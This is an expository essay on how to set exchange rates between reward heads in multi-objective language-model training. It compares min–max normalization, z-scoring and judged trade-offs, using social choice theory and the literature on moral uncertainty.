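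## The view that equal ranges are fair: relative utilitarianism

A designer who leaves every weight at 1 after normalizing may think that equal weights on normalized scores treat the criteria fairly. Welfare economists have studied a similar rule for people, called relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utility so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then adds the results. Several theorems derive the rule from a few conditions on how society should choose. The arithmetic is the same as in min–max normalization with equal weights. If the theorems carried over from people to reward heads, principles of fairness would determine the exchange rate between helpfulness and safety, without anyone having to judge it.

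### Why rankings are not enough

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is about rules that turn individual rankings into a ranking for society. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains it to engineers who have to divide up scarce resources such as grid capacity. If there are at least three options and people may rank them in any way, no rule can satisfy all three of the following conditions. Society must prefer x to y if everyone does. Its ranking of x and y may depend only on how people rank those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives). No single person may dictate the result.

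Rankings do not show how much anyone has at stake. If Anna prefers x to y and Ben prefers y to x, their rankings give no reason to side with either of them. Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels does not solve this if each person has a private scale with its own zero and unit. With such scales, we can know that Anna's step from x to y is twice as large as her step from y to z, but we cannot compare either step with Ben's. A rule that respects this limit must give the same answer after we multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten. Arrow's result still holds under that requirement, so the only rules left are those that follow one person.

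Allowing some comparisons between people avoids this problem. Hall and colleagues sort the possible rules by the comparisons they need. If we can tell who is worse off but not by how much, we can judge each option by the position of the worst-off person. If we can compare people's gains and losses but not their absolute levels of welfare, we get weighted sums. Adding up rewards therefore assumes that a gain on one reward head is comparable with a loss on another.

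If a benchmark outcome is available, such as no service at all, a designer who doubts this could instead rank options by the product of each person's gain over the benchmark, as in John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten then multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking doesn't change. The product still implies exchange rates, however. If an output gains g₁ over the benchmark on one reward and g₂ on another, a small improvement on the first is worth g₂/g₁ times as much as an equal improvement on the second. Improvements therefore count for more on the reward that has gained less so far, and the size of each gain depends on the choice of benchmark.

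### Harsanyi's open weights

John Harsanyi reached weighted sums in 1955 by another route, which does not start from comparisons between people. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state his theorem for a finite set of options and all the lotteries over them, where a lottery gives each option some probability. Every person ranks the lotteries in line with the axioms of expected utility theory. For each person i there is then a utility function uᵢ such that i prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility. (Economists call this a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.) Society's own ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms. The only link between the two is a Pareto condition. If everyone finds lottery p at least as good as q, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers p, society strictly prefers it too. From these assumptions it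 follows that society's utility is

u(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

for some positive weights and a constant c. For given utility functions, the weights are unique as long as each person distinguishes some pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent.

But the theorem does not determine the size of the weights. Doubling Anna's utilities and halving her weight changes nothing, just as changing a reward's divisor can have the same effect as changing its weight. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give two examples of weights that Harsanyi's conditions permit. Society may give almost no weight to a person whose taste it considers bad, which is paternalistic, or extra weight to someone whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's, to protect minorities. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, calls a theory incomplete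 if its users must choose the weights in every case.

### Equal ranges

Relative utilitarianism completes the theory by setting each weight to the inverse of the person's range:

wᵢ = 1 / (max uᵢ − min uᵢ)

where the maximum and minimum run over all the options.

Suppose Anna and Ben have to agree on one of three flats, A, B and C. Anna likes A best and C worst. She is indifferent between B and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of A and a 20 percent chance of C, so her normalized utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.8 and 0. Ben likes C best and A worst. He is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 30 percent chance of C and a 70 percent chance of A, so his utilities are 0, 0.3 and 1. The totals are 1, 1.1 and 1, so they should take B.

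If B were not on offer, the ranges would stay the same and the rule would rank A and C equally, even if Anna could not manage the stairs in C while Ben merely liked the view from it. Each of them has a range of 1, regardless of how much suffering or pleasure lies between the two ends.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, nonetheless showed that only this rule satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, applied to preferences over lotteries. Like Arrow, they start without assuming any comparisons between people. Brandl lists their axioms. Anonymity requires society's ranking to stay the same if people swap preferences, and monotonicity requires society to respond positively when a person comes to favour an option. Society must also be indifferent when everybody is. The other axioms are continuity, non-triviality, no ill will, and the independence of redundant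 alternatives, which replaces Arrow's independence condition.

An option is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and some lottery over the other options. Society's ranking of those other options must not depend on how people value the redundant one. It may depend on how strong people's preferences among the other options are, which Arrow's condition forbids. Brandl illustrates the difference with two people and three options, whose utilities are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (α, α). Each person ranks the third option in the middle for every α between 0 and 1, so under Arrow's condition society has to rank the options the same way whether the third is almost worthless to both people or almost perfect for both. Relative utilitarianism adds the utilities to get 1, 1 and 2α, so it ranks the third option last when α is below one half and first when it is above.

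In exchange, the rule violates Arrow's original condition, because a person's best and worst options set the scale for comparing all the others, even if nobody is considering those two. According to the quotation that opens Dhillon and Mertens's paper, any such rule has to do this, because we can only tell how strongly somebody prefers x to y by comparing both with other options.

### The assumptions that set the rate

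It is surprising that a theorem can start without comparisons between people and finish with a definite rate of exchange between them. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, raises the question about a related derivation. All its axioms contribute, she writes, but if one has to single out an axiom as the source of comparability, it must be anonymity, which rules out different scales for different people. (Börgers and Choo report that the published version of this derivation contains errors, and they do not know whether it can be repaired.)

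Brandl's proof makes it easier to see what each assumption does. It also allows people to disagree about probabilities. When people agree about probabilities, the result is close to that of Dhillon and Mertens. Brandl first uses a monotonicity axiom and some milder conditions to show that a person's weight can depend only on that person's own preferences. Independence of redundant alternatives then makes the weight a constant, and anonymity makes all the constants equal. Brandl also describes what dropping an axiom would allow. Without independence of redundant alternatives, society could give more weight to people whose preferences are closer to some fixed ideal. Without anonymity, it could count one person double and still satisfy every other condition.

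Anonymity alone does not determine that the range is the unit, because dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation would also treat people alike. Independence of redundant alternatives rules out the standard deviation, because moving a redundant option up or down between a person's best and worst options changes the standard deviation but not the range. So in these theorems the redundancy axiom fixes the unit, and anonymity then sets the exchange rate at one unit for one unit.

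Karni and Weymark give a more direct argument that needs only one set of preferences. They consider two lotteries, p and q, about which two people disagree and everyone else is indifferent. Their impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent too if the two people's preferences are equally strong. They measure the strength of a person's preference by finding the mixture of that person's best and worst options that the person considers as good as p, doing the same for q, and taking the difference between the two mixtures' probabilities of the best option. In the example, Anna's preference for A over B has a strength of 0.2, and Ben's for B over A has a strength of 0.3.

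The rest of the proof is brief. By Harsanyi's theorem, society maximizes a weighted sum. If one person gains d from moving to p and the other loses d, and society is indifferent, then

w₁d − w₂d = 0

so the weights are equal. The same holds for every pair of people.

The exchange rate here depends on how one measures strength of preference. If we decided that Ben's feelings run twice as deep as Anna's and counted his strength of preference double, the same axiom would give him twice her weight. Impartiality between equally strong preferences is therefore compatible with any exchange rate. Karni and Weymark call their measure a normative judgment and accept that it treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they do not. Here they follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who held that such equality rests on ethical principle, since science cannot demonstrate it. They also give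 some reasons for preferring their measure, such as simplicity, but concede that these are contentious. They do not claim that their theorem is a compelling reason to use relative utilitarianism for collective decisions.

### Rates revealed by a planner's choices

Börgers and Choo's approach bears most directly on whether an exchange rate is something one finds or something one sets. They imagine watching a social planner choose among lotteries while knowing everyone's preferences. If the planner's choices satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, they reveal the rate at which she trades one person's interests against another's. One looks for two lotteries, p and q, such that the planner is indifferent between them, person i prefers p, person j prefers q, and nobody else minds. The rate is

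(Φᵢ(p) − Φᵢ(q)) / (Φⱼ(q) − Φⱼ(p)) = wⱼ / wᵢ

where Φ is a person's utility on the scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a planner is indifferent between flats A and B. If they move from A to B, Anna loses 0.2 and Ben gains 0.3. The planner's exchange rate is 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, so she gives Anna one and a half times Ben's weight. Under relative utilitarianism the rate would be 1, and she would choose B.

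Three axioms together imply that the rate is 1 for every pair of people and every combination of preferences in the set that Börgers and Choo consider. Separability requires the rate between Anna and Ben to depend only on their own preferences, which rules out extra weight for people in a minority. Invariance requires the rate to stay the same when somebody changes their mind about a redundant option. If enough different preferences are possible, a chain of such changes can connect any two preferences, so each person's weight must be the same whatever they want, which rules out paternalism. Anonymity then makes the weights equal across people.

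Börgers and Choo describe this as a positive approach, not a normative account of how a planner should compare people. They regard the moral appeal of the axioms as irrelevant to their result. To them it matters whether the axioms describe how planners actually choose, and they leave that question open. An observer who follows their method discovers only the planner's own rate. A planner who always gives Anna one and a half times the weight of anyone else satisfies every condition except anonymity, and the planner's choices would not show that this weighting was a mistake. Karni and Weymark add that the revealed weights depend on which utility functions are used to represent people's preferences, so inferring a comparison of well-being from the weights requires a further argument for using the scale from 0 to 1.

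A designer can try the same thought experiment on a combined reward. Suppose a change to the model moves one percent of its probability from the least helpful output to the most helpful one, and also moves enough probability from safe outputs to unsafe ones to lower average safety by one percent of its range. If she uses min–max normalization with equal weights, she has to regard the new model as exactly as good as the old one. If she would refuse the change, equal ranges do not express her priorities.

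### Exaggeration

Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects practical reasons that computer scientists give for normalizing people's utilities. One is that it gives everyone an equal say, as if each voter had one vote to spread over the options. Another is that it stops people from exaggerating. If a group divides goods to maximize the sum of reported utilities, anyone who reports the highest number for every item gets everything. Fixing the scale makes this tactic useless.

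Normalization does not make honesty the best policy, however. In the example, Ben can report that B is as bad for him as A. The totals for A, B and C become 1, 0.8 and 1. If Anna and Ben then toss a coin between A and C, his expected utility by his true preferences is 0.5, compared with 0.3 if he had been honest. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* studies this kind of misreporting when people divide several goods and may report any utility function of a standard shape. In one possible result, nobody can gain by changing their own report, and the division is roughly what a market would produce if everyone started with the same income and acted on their true preferences.

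This argument is weaker in training because a reward head has no stake in the outcome. It would apply if separate teams maintained the heads and each wanted its own criterion to count for more. Normalizing would stop a team from gaining influence by multiplying its scores by ten, but the team could still, like Ben, give the lowest score to every output it considered less than ideal.

Aziz adds a justification that needs no comparison between people. If an outcome achieves at least a fraction α of the highest possible normalized total, then no alternative would multiply everyone's utility by more than 1/α. This still holds if we rescale anyone's utilities. For instance, if an outcome achieves 80 percent of the maximum, no alternative would raise everyone's utility by more than 25 percent. But the same proof works for a sum with any positive weights, so it supports maximizing some weighted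 sum without favouring equal ranges over other ways of setting the weights.

### From people to reward heads

The formal resemblance to multi-objective training is close:

| Social choice | Multi-objective training |
|---|---|
| Person | Reward head |
| Option | Possible output for a prompt |
| Lottery over options | Policy |
| Expected utility of a lottery | Average reward under a policy |
| Utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Min–max normalized reward |
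| Society's ranking of lotteries | Ranking of policies by average combined reward |

For a given prompt, a policy is a lottery over outputs in the economists' sense. Reinforcement learning evaluates policies by their average reward, as expected utility theory requires. (The KL penalty is a separate term and does not fit this scheme.) Suppose the designer accepts the Pareto condition for reward heads, so that a policy with at least as high an average on every head is at least as good. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the combined reward must be a weighted sum, which is a more principled reason for adding rewards than convenience.

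The condition that makes the weights unique also carries over. For each head, there must be two policies whose average rewards differ only on that head. This usually holds when there are many more outputs than heads. It fails if one reward is 1 minus another, as in the three-output example from the GDPO paper, because any policy change that moves one average then moves the other.

But the Pareto condition is less compelling for criteria than for people. Suppose one head scores safety and another scores helpfulness, each as 0 or 1. Half of one policy's outputs are both safe and helpful, and the other half are neither. A second policy gives safe but useless answers half the time and helpful but unsafe ones the other half. Both policies average 0.5 on both heads, so the Pareto condition requires the designer to be indifferent. Yet she may well prefer the first policy, because half its answers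 are good, while the second gives no good answers and its unsafe ones are effective. We can assume that each person has already taken into account everything that matters to them, but a safety head scores only safety, so neither head's score reflects the value of having both qualities in the same output. If that value matters, the combined reward should not be a weighted sum, whatever the weights.

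The scores also mean something different. Anna's 0.8 for flat B means that she would swap B for an 80 percent chance of A. A learned head's scores only reflect how reliably annotators tell outputs apart. If min–max normalization gives an answer 0.8 for helpfulness, nobody has judged that answer to be worth an 80 percent chance of the best one.

Sen raised a similar problem for Harsanyi's theorem, and John Weymark later made it precise. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents a person's ranking of lotteries, but so does any increasing transformation of it, and a weighted sum of the transformed utilities need not represent society's ranking. Karni and Weymark need their normative assumption to answer this objection. A designer who adds normalized rewards must similarly assume, for each head, that equal steps in its score are equally valuable. Rescaling the ends of the scale does not make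 the steps between them equally valuable.

### Equal treatment of criteria

Anonymity has an obvious moral basis when it concerns people, because Ben could reasonably complain if society gave him less weight than Anna just for being Ben. Nobody has a similar complaint if brevity counts for less than safety. Criteria matter because of what they do for the people who use a model or are affected by it, and there is no reason to expect every criterion to benefit those people equally. Even for people, Hall and colleagues treat anonymity as optional and note that it may not suit applications where some agents have priority over others, and designers of language models normally do give some criteria priority over others.

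Invariance is also harder to defend for reward heads. For people, it prevents society from giving someone less weight because of what they want, but what a reward head measures is the main reason to give it a high or low weight. Together, invariance and anonymity yield equal weights by ignoring what each person wants and who they are. Doing the same in training would mean setting the weights without considering which head measures safety and which measures brevity.

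Another difficulty is that designers choose the number of criteria, whereas the number of people is given. If Anna has a twin with the same preferences, society should count them both, because two people must live with the result. There is no such reason to count a duplicate reward head, but it gives its criterion extra influence under min–max normalization, just as it does under z-scoring. In the earlier example with five responses, adding a second helpfulness head would make a safety point worth 5 helpfulness points under min–max normalization, instead of 10.

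The comparison with social choice works better if the heads represent people. Suppose a developer trains a separate reward head on the judgments of each of several communities, and the communities disagree about what makes a good answer. Giving every head the same range would then be a way to give every community an equal say, and a community that got less weight would have grounds for complaint. The developer would still have to decide whether larger communities should count for more. Hall and colleagues mention the number of individuals an agent represents as one possible basis for unequal weights.

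### All options or a sample

The theorems also measure each person's range, from worst option to best, over a fixed set of options. Min–max normalization usually measures the range over a sample, often a rollout group of about eight. Such a group is too small for Börgers and Choo's proof, which requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, though the factor of six is only a technical requirement.

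The two kinds of range can lead to very different exchange rates. Suppose eight answers to a question about baking bread have helpfulness scores from 2 to 9 on a scale of 0 to 10, and safety scores from 0.97 to 0.99 on a scale of 0 to 1. If we divide by the ranges in the group, which are 7 and 0.02, one safety point is worth 350 helpfulness points, and the trivial difference in safety between the safest and least safe answers counts as much as the difference in helpfulness between the most and least helpful. If we divide by the full scales, one safety point is worth 10 helpfulness points, and the difference in safety hardly matters.

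Range normalization is therefore closer to relative utilitarianism than min–max normalization over a group is, provided that some possible output reaches each limit. It also keeps the exchange rate the same from one prompt to the next. For people, the rate can't be held constant in the original units, because the unit of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is arbitrary for each new set of preferences. A rule-based head has a unit that persists across prompts, and a designer who chose that unit with care has reason to want the same rate for a bread recipe as for a question about medication.

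Applying the theorems literally would also cause problems. The full set of options for a prompt contains every text the model could write, including nonsense and detailed instructions for a massacre. For learned heads, the extremes over this set are often unknown. Even where they are known, they may belong to outputs that the policy will never produce, yet they would determine how much the small differences in safety between ordinary answers count. A designer could restrict the set to reasonable outputs, but the exchange rate would then depend on which outputs she considered reasonable. Karni and Weymark list the same sensitivity to the set of options among the drawbacks of relative utilitarianism for people.

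## The view that equal variance gives each criterion an equal say

When each person's utilities are scaled to the same range, one extreme option can change how much all of that person's other preferences count. The standard deviation is usually less sensitive to a single extreme. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) tentatively defend dividing each utility function by its standard deviation, which they call variance normalization. They argue that this gives every utility function an equal say.

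Their main interest is moral uncertainty. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct might choose the option A with the highest expected choice-worthiness:

c₁u₁(A) + … + cₙuₙ(A)

Here cᵢ is her credence in theory i, the probability she gives to its being right, and uᵢ(A) is the strength of the reasons for A according to that theory. As with people's utilities, each theory's unit is arbitrary. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) repeats Brian Hedden's example of a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Total utilitarianism favours the policy and average utilitarianism opposes it. Counting a unit of total happiness the same as a unit of average happiness practically settles the question, because one should then adopt the policy unless one is more than 99.9999999916 percent confident in average utilitarianism.

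### Six rules and one terrible flat

A statistical normalization method rescales utility functions so that they all have the same value of some chosen statistic. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving moral theories equal ranges. Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli each mentioned an alternative to show that this choice was arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add three more alternatives.

To see how the rules differ, suppose Anna and Ben are now choosing among 101 flats. Anna wants a garden, so she gives a utility of 1 to the 51 flats that have one and 0 to the rest. Ben wants a short commute, so he gives 1 to 50 flats near his work and 0 to 50 others. The last flat has a garden but is above a nightclub, and Ben gives it −20.

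| Rule | Statistic made equal | Anna | Ben | Weight of a garden relative to a short commute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best minus worst | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Max–mean | Best minus mean | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Mean–min | Mean minus worst | 0.50 | 20.3 | 40 |
| Variance | Standard deviation | 0.50 | 2.09 | 4.2 |
| Median deviation | Average distance from the median | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two options | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.8 |

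Without the nightclub flat, every rule would give a garden and a short commute the same weight. With it, Ben loses influence over the ordinary flats under all six rules, but he loses five times as much under equal ranges as under equal variances. Equal ranges also protect him less from ending up in the nightclub flat. If they choose it over a flat near his work that has no garden, Anna gains 1 and Ben loses 21. Under equal ranges, the gain and the loss count equally, so the two flats tie. Under equal variances, Ben's loss counts five times as much as Anna's gain.

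Max–mean does well here only because the extreme flat is a bad one. If Ben had adored one flat, mean–min would have looked good and max–mean terrible. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both rules because a theory and its mirror image should have the same influence. The example does not favour variance over the last two rules in the table, which limit the effect of the nightclub even more.

Their main argument against equal ranges is the case of Sophie, who can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99 percent credence in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Equal ranges make a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the utilitarian one. Her family hardly counts by comparison, so the method tells her not to lie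 even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001 percent. Equal ranges therefore give far more influence to a theory that sorts nearly all options into two classes than to one with a few remote extremes.

Pass-or-fail reward heads resemble the absolutist theory, and learned heads with occasional extreme scores resemble the utilitarian one. In a small rollout group, though, min–max and z-scoring cannot differ by much, because the range of n scores is always between 2 and √(2n) standard deviations. With eight outputs the limits are 2 and 4, so switching from min–max to z-scoring changes an exchange rate by at most a factor of 2. With a batch of 1,024 outputs, the factor can be as high as about 23.

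### Two ways to define an equal say

A utility function that gives every option the same number has no influence, because adding it to a sum changes no ranking. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such a function uniform and measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest one. With n options, a utility function is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, and the uniform functions form a line through that space. The closest uniform function to u gives every option the mean m of u, and the distance is

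√((u₁ − m)² + … + (uₙ − m)²) = √n · σ

In one of their examples, a theory gives two options the values −4 and 1, while another gives them 3 and 4. The distances are 3.54 and 0.71, so the theory with the wider gap has five times the influence. Giving all theories the same distance means giving them the same standard deviation. (The article states that the distance equals σ, but the missing factor √n is the same for every theory and does not affect the conclusion.)

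The result depends on how one measures distance, and the formula uses Euclidean distance. If we add up absolute differences instead, the argument supports equal median deviations, and if we count only the largest difference, it supports equal ranges, and therefore relative utilitarianism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that Euclidean distance is the only one in this family that treats all directions alike, but they concede that this argument alone does not establish their rule.

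Their other argument uses voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose we rank options by expected choice-worthiness, given some unknown spread of credence over theories. If we shift a tiny amount of credence, p, to a theory T that ranks A above B, this can reverse their order only if B was ahead by less than about p · (T(A) − T(B)). The chance of a reversal is therefore proportional to the gap T(A) − T(B). Averaged over pairs of options, the chance that T changes the decision is proportional to its mean difference. If an equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, we should equalize mean differences.

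But a changed decision is worth more, by T's standard, when the gap between T(A) and T(B) is wide. Multiplying the chance of a reversal by the gain gives a quantity proportional to (T(A) − T(B))². The average of that square over all pairs is twice the variance, so an equal expected gain requires equal variances. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this version more natural. Their proof assumes great ignorance about the competing theories, including that no option is more likely than another to rank highest. Designers of reward heads know more than that and can predict, for instance, that refusing a dangerous request will score well on safety and badly on helpfulness.

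### Z-scored rewards and the choice of a measure

Z-scoring reward heads has the same form as variance normalization. In a rollout group of eight, every z-scored head whose scores vary lies √8 from the uniform line. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe their variance normalization proposal as comparing theories by their z-scores, and in a footnote they suggest more speculatively that the method could combine goods that may be incommensurable, such as a development programme's effects on wellbeing and on the environment. A designer with several criteria faces a similar problem.

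Training differs from the theory in what it averages over. The theory needs a measure, which sets how much each option counts towards the mean and variance. MacAskill and colleagues show why with two moral theories that give options A, B, C and D the values (18, 16, 6, 0) and (10, 4, 4, 22). Both have a variance of 54. If we list two morally equivalent ways of doing D as separate options, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory, which favours D, loses influence. A measure gives each option a size, and splitting D splits its size too, so both variances stay at 54.

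Each sampled output in a rollout group counts once, so the policy's own probabilities replace a chosen measure. An answer that appears in three nearly identical wordings counts three times. A person using the analogous method would weight options by how likely she currently thinks they are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this because the comparison between theories would shift as she learned more and made decisions. They prefer her fundamental prior, which stays the same. The closest equivalent in training is a fixed set of outputs selected in advance.

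But somebody has to select that set, and the choice is a judgement about what should count. If the nightclub flat were one option in 11, with the others still evenly divided, a garden would weigh 12 times as much as a short commute, instead of 4.2 times. If it were one in 1,001, a garden would weigh 1.6 times as much. Under equal ranges, the figure would be 21 in every case. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that a person does have some prior, whether it is merely a fact about her psychology or something that rationality constrains. This reply is less helpful for reward heads, because a developer assembling a calibration set has no such prior to consult. Adding prompts on which safety scores vary widely would reduce the safety head's influence on all other prompts.

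Another choice is whether to normalize within each decision, as group statistics do, or across all the decisions one might face, as dataset statistics try to do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the wider set, partly because normalizing within each decision can lead to cycles. Their example also applies to training. Suppose three heads with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 score outputs A, B and C as (0, 1, 2), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0). With only two outputs in a group, normalization again reduces each head to a weighted vote. B then beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, completing the cycle. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and Ord, who co-wrote the article, tentatively favor normalizing within each decision, because they think it would be very hard to know where an option ranks among all conceivable ones.

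### A search without a clear winner

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong describes his work on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. He writes that the work failed in a certain sense, because they found no normalization that was clearly superior in every way. He calls min–max the dumbest of the methods but finds that it has the best formal properties. For example, duplicate options don't affect it, even without a measure.

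Under variance normalization, irrelevant information can also change how much influence each utility function has. Suppose a person will face a certain choice with probability 1/2, and a utility function has variance σ² over the options in that choice. Across all possible plans of action, the choice contributes (1/2)²σ², or σ²/4, to the variance of expected utility. Now suppose she will first learn whether a distant star looks slightly redder or bluer than expected, which matters to none of the utility functions. If the two are equally likely, she can plan separately for two situations, each with probability 1/4. The contribution falls to 2 · (1/4)²σ², or σ²/8, so the functions that depend most on this choice gain influence because of the star. Armstrong considers this a big worry. The star doesn't affect ranges, because 1/4 + 1/4 is still 1/2.

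He liked max–mean most, because he saw an agent's job as moving the outcome from random to best. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) replaces the random starting point with a "random dictator" policy, which picks one utility function at random, according to the functions' probabilities, and follows its best policy. Duplicate options then make no difference, but more probable utility functions gain weight twice, once from the normalization and once from their probability. Suppose two functions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and each scores 1 under its own best policy and 0 under the other's. The rule divides the more probable function by 1 − 0.9 and the other by 1 − 0.1. After multiplying by the probabilities, the more probable function counts 81 times as much as the other, compared with 9 times from the probabilities alone.

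A comment on Armstrong's earlier post argues that listing every possible policy is often infeasible, and that some kind of variance is probably the best choice when one has to work from samples. This applies to reinforcement learning, which can estimate a standard deviation from sampled outputs but may never sample the best or worst output.

Some people also hoped that variance normalization would discourage exaggeration like Ben's in the three-flat example. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that under equal ranges the best strategy is to report 1 for everything above some threshold and 0 for everything below it. Someone whose true utilities for four options are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 would report 1, 1, 0 and 0. This widens the gap between the middle options fivefold, from 0.2 to 1, and leaves the gap between best and worst at 1. Under equal variances, the same report widens the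 middle gap from 0.55 to 2 standard deviations but shrinks the gap between best and worst from 2.8 to 2.

This protection depends on everyone agreeing about how probable the outcomes are. The voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned Demski that people rarely agree on this, and that variance normalization encourages particularly bad strategic voting. Demski came to think that equal ranges were probably better in practice.

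The scores from a pass-or-fail reward head look just like an exaggerated report, although no strategy is involved. Under min–max normalization, replacing a graded safety score with a pass mark magnifies differences near the threshold without reducing the gap between the best and worst outputs, whereas under z-scoring that gap usually shrinks.

### Small stakes and grave ones

Perhaps some criteria should not have equal influence. MacAskill and colleagues agree with Sepielli that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If a question is minor according to a theory, we should represent it as minor. Likewise, a brevity head should have little influence if the worst effect of a long answer is to waste a minute of somebody's time.

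Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that normalization could have three aims: to describe how theories really compare, to depart deliberately from the true comparison, or to supply a common scale where no true comparison exists. They disagree among themselves about whether an equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare, but they are more confident about the other two aims. A theory might, for example, forbid lying unless the lie would do as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. On the natural comparison with utilitarianism, a credence of 0.0001 percent in this theory would rule out almost any lie, and normalization prevents that. A designer might similarly want to limit the influence of a head that occasionally scores −1,000.

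In their book, MacAskill and colleagues argue that no statistical rule shows how theories really compare. They imagine two forms of utilitarianism that give human lives the same value, but only one also values animals. For an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals, the humans-only theory gives values of 0, 100 and 100, and the wider theory gives 0, 100 and 500. Scaling the two theories to equal variance would make human lives worth only 22 percent as much on the wider theory as on the humans-only one, merely because the wider theory also values animals.

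Another of their examples is Meursault, who gradually stops believing that anything has value. A statistical rule gives more weight to whatever he still values, so the total stays the same until he values nothing, when it drops to zero at once. As the outputs in a group become more alike in length, z-scoring treats the brevity head the same way.

MacAskill and colleagues also don't think it is a fault in a comparison if the theory with the highest stakes dominates. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists did the calculations, this hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but that was no reason to treat the destruction of the planet as less bad.

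A designer can use weights to give safety more say, but weights and credences measure different things. In moral uncertainty, theories get an equal say when a person has equal credence in them, meaning she thinks they are equally likely to be true. A designer who gives brevity a weight of 0.3 thinks that brevity and safety both matter to different degrees, not that there is a 30 percent chance that brevity is the true goal.

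### When there may be no rate to find

Some theories may not be comparable. MacAskill and colleagues describe Beth, who is certain that if pleasure and artistic achievement are both valuable, their values are incomparable. A statistical rule will still give an exchange rate between a theory that values only pleasure and one that values only achievement. MacAskill and colleagues see this as a reason to deny that such rates are facts about value, but they accept variance normalization as a way for someone like Beth to decide when there is no such fact.

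Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, is more sceptical. His character Extani wonders whether he may eat fish, because he cannot decide between the moral theories of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. Even if each philosopher supplied a function to maximize, Extani would need a justified exchange rate between their units, and Aboodi finds it hard to imagine how Extani could know the facts that determine one. Aboodi thinks applying a structural method, such as Lockhart's, would be arbitrary here.

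Another of Aboodi's characters, Inti, avoids the difficulty by evaluating her options under both hypotheses herself, using a single unit. If animal suffering is negligible, eating the fish is worth 1 and avoiding it is worth −1. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, eating the fish is worth −6, but avoiding it is still worth −1 because her frustration is equally bad either way. If she considers the hypotheses equally likely, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has an expected value of −1, so she doesn't eat the fish.

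A designer whose reward heads come from separate datasets and annotators is in Extani's position. If she can say in a single unit how bad an unsafe answer is and how bad a rambling one is, she is in Inti's position and has compared the two herself.

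## The view that exchange rates have to be judged

Inti can compare her options because she has valued them all in one unit herself. Decision analysts, who advise governments and companies on choices with several objectives, think there is no substitute for doing this. In a defence planning example from *Multiple Objective Decision Making* (2015), no market sets a price on a unit of deterrence, so the planners have to decide how much it matters relative to their other objectives. Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one objective must gain to make up for a loss on another. This is an exchange rate, and in Keeney's view a good one expresses the decision maker's values. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Keeney's textbook with Howard Raiffa, is meant to help people examine their preferences systematically until they can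 state such trade-offs.

Decision analysts don't object to normalizing. Training slides from INCOSE, an international society of systems engineers, list failing to normalize as a mistake, but they also list failing to use swing weights, which are weights chosen to fit the ranges used to normalize.

### A weight belongs to a range

Choosing the weights in a weighted sum requires judging, for example, whether raising an answer's safety from 0.97 to 0.99 is worth more than raising its helpfulness from 2 to 9. Most designers would probably agree that safety is more important than helpfulness, but that doesn't settle the question. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* states that weights must be proportional to the relative value of unit changes. Under min–max normalization, one unit is the whole range from the worst score to the best, so the weight has to express the value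 of moving across that range. If the range halves, the weight should normally halve too.

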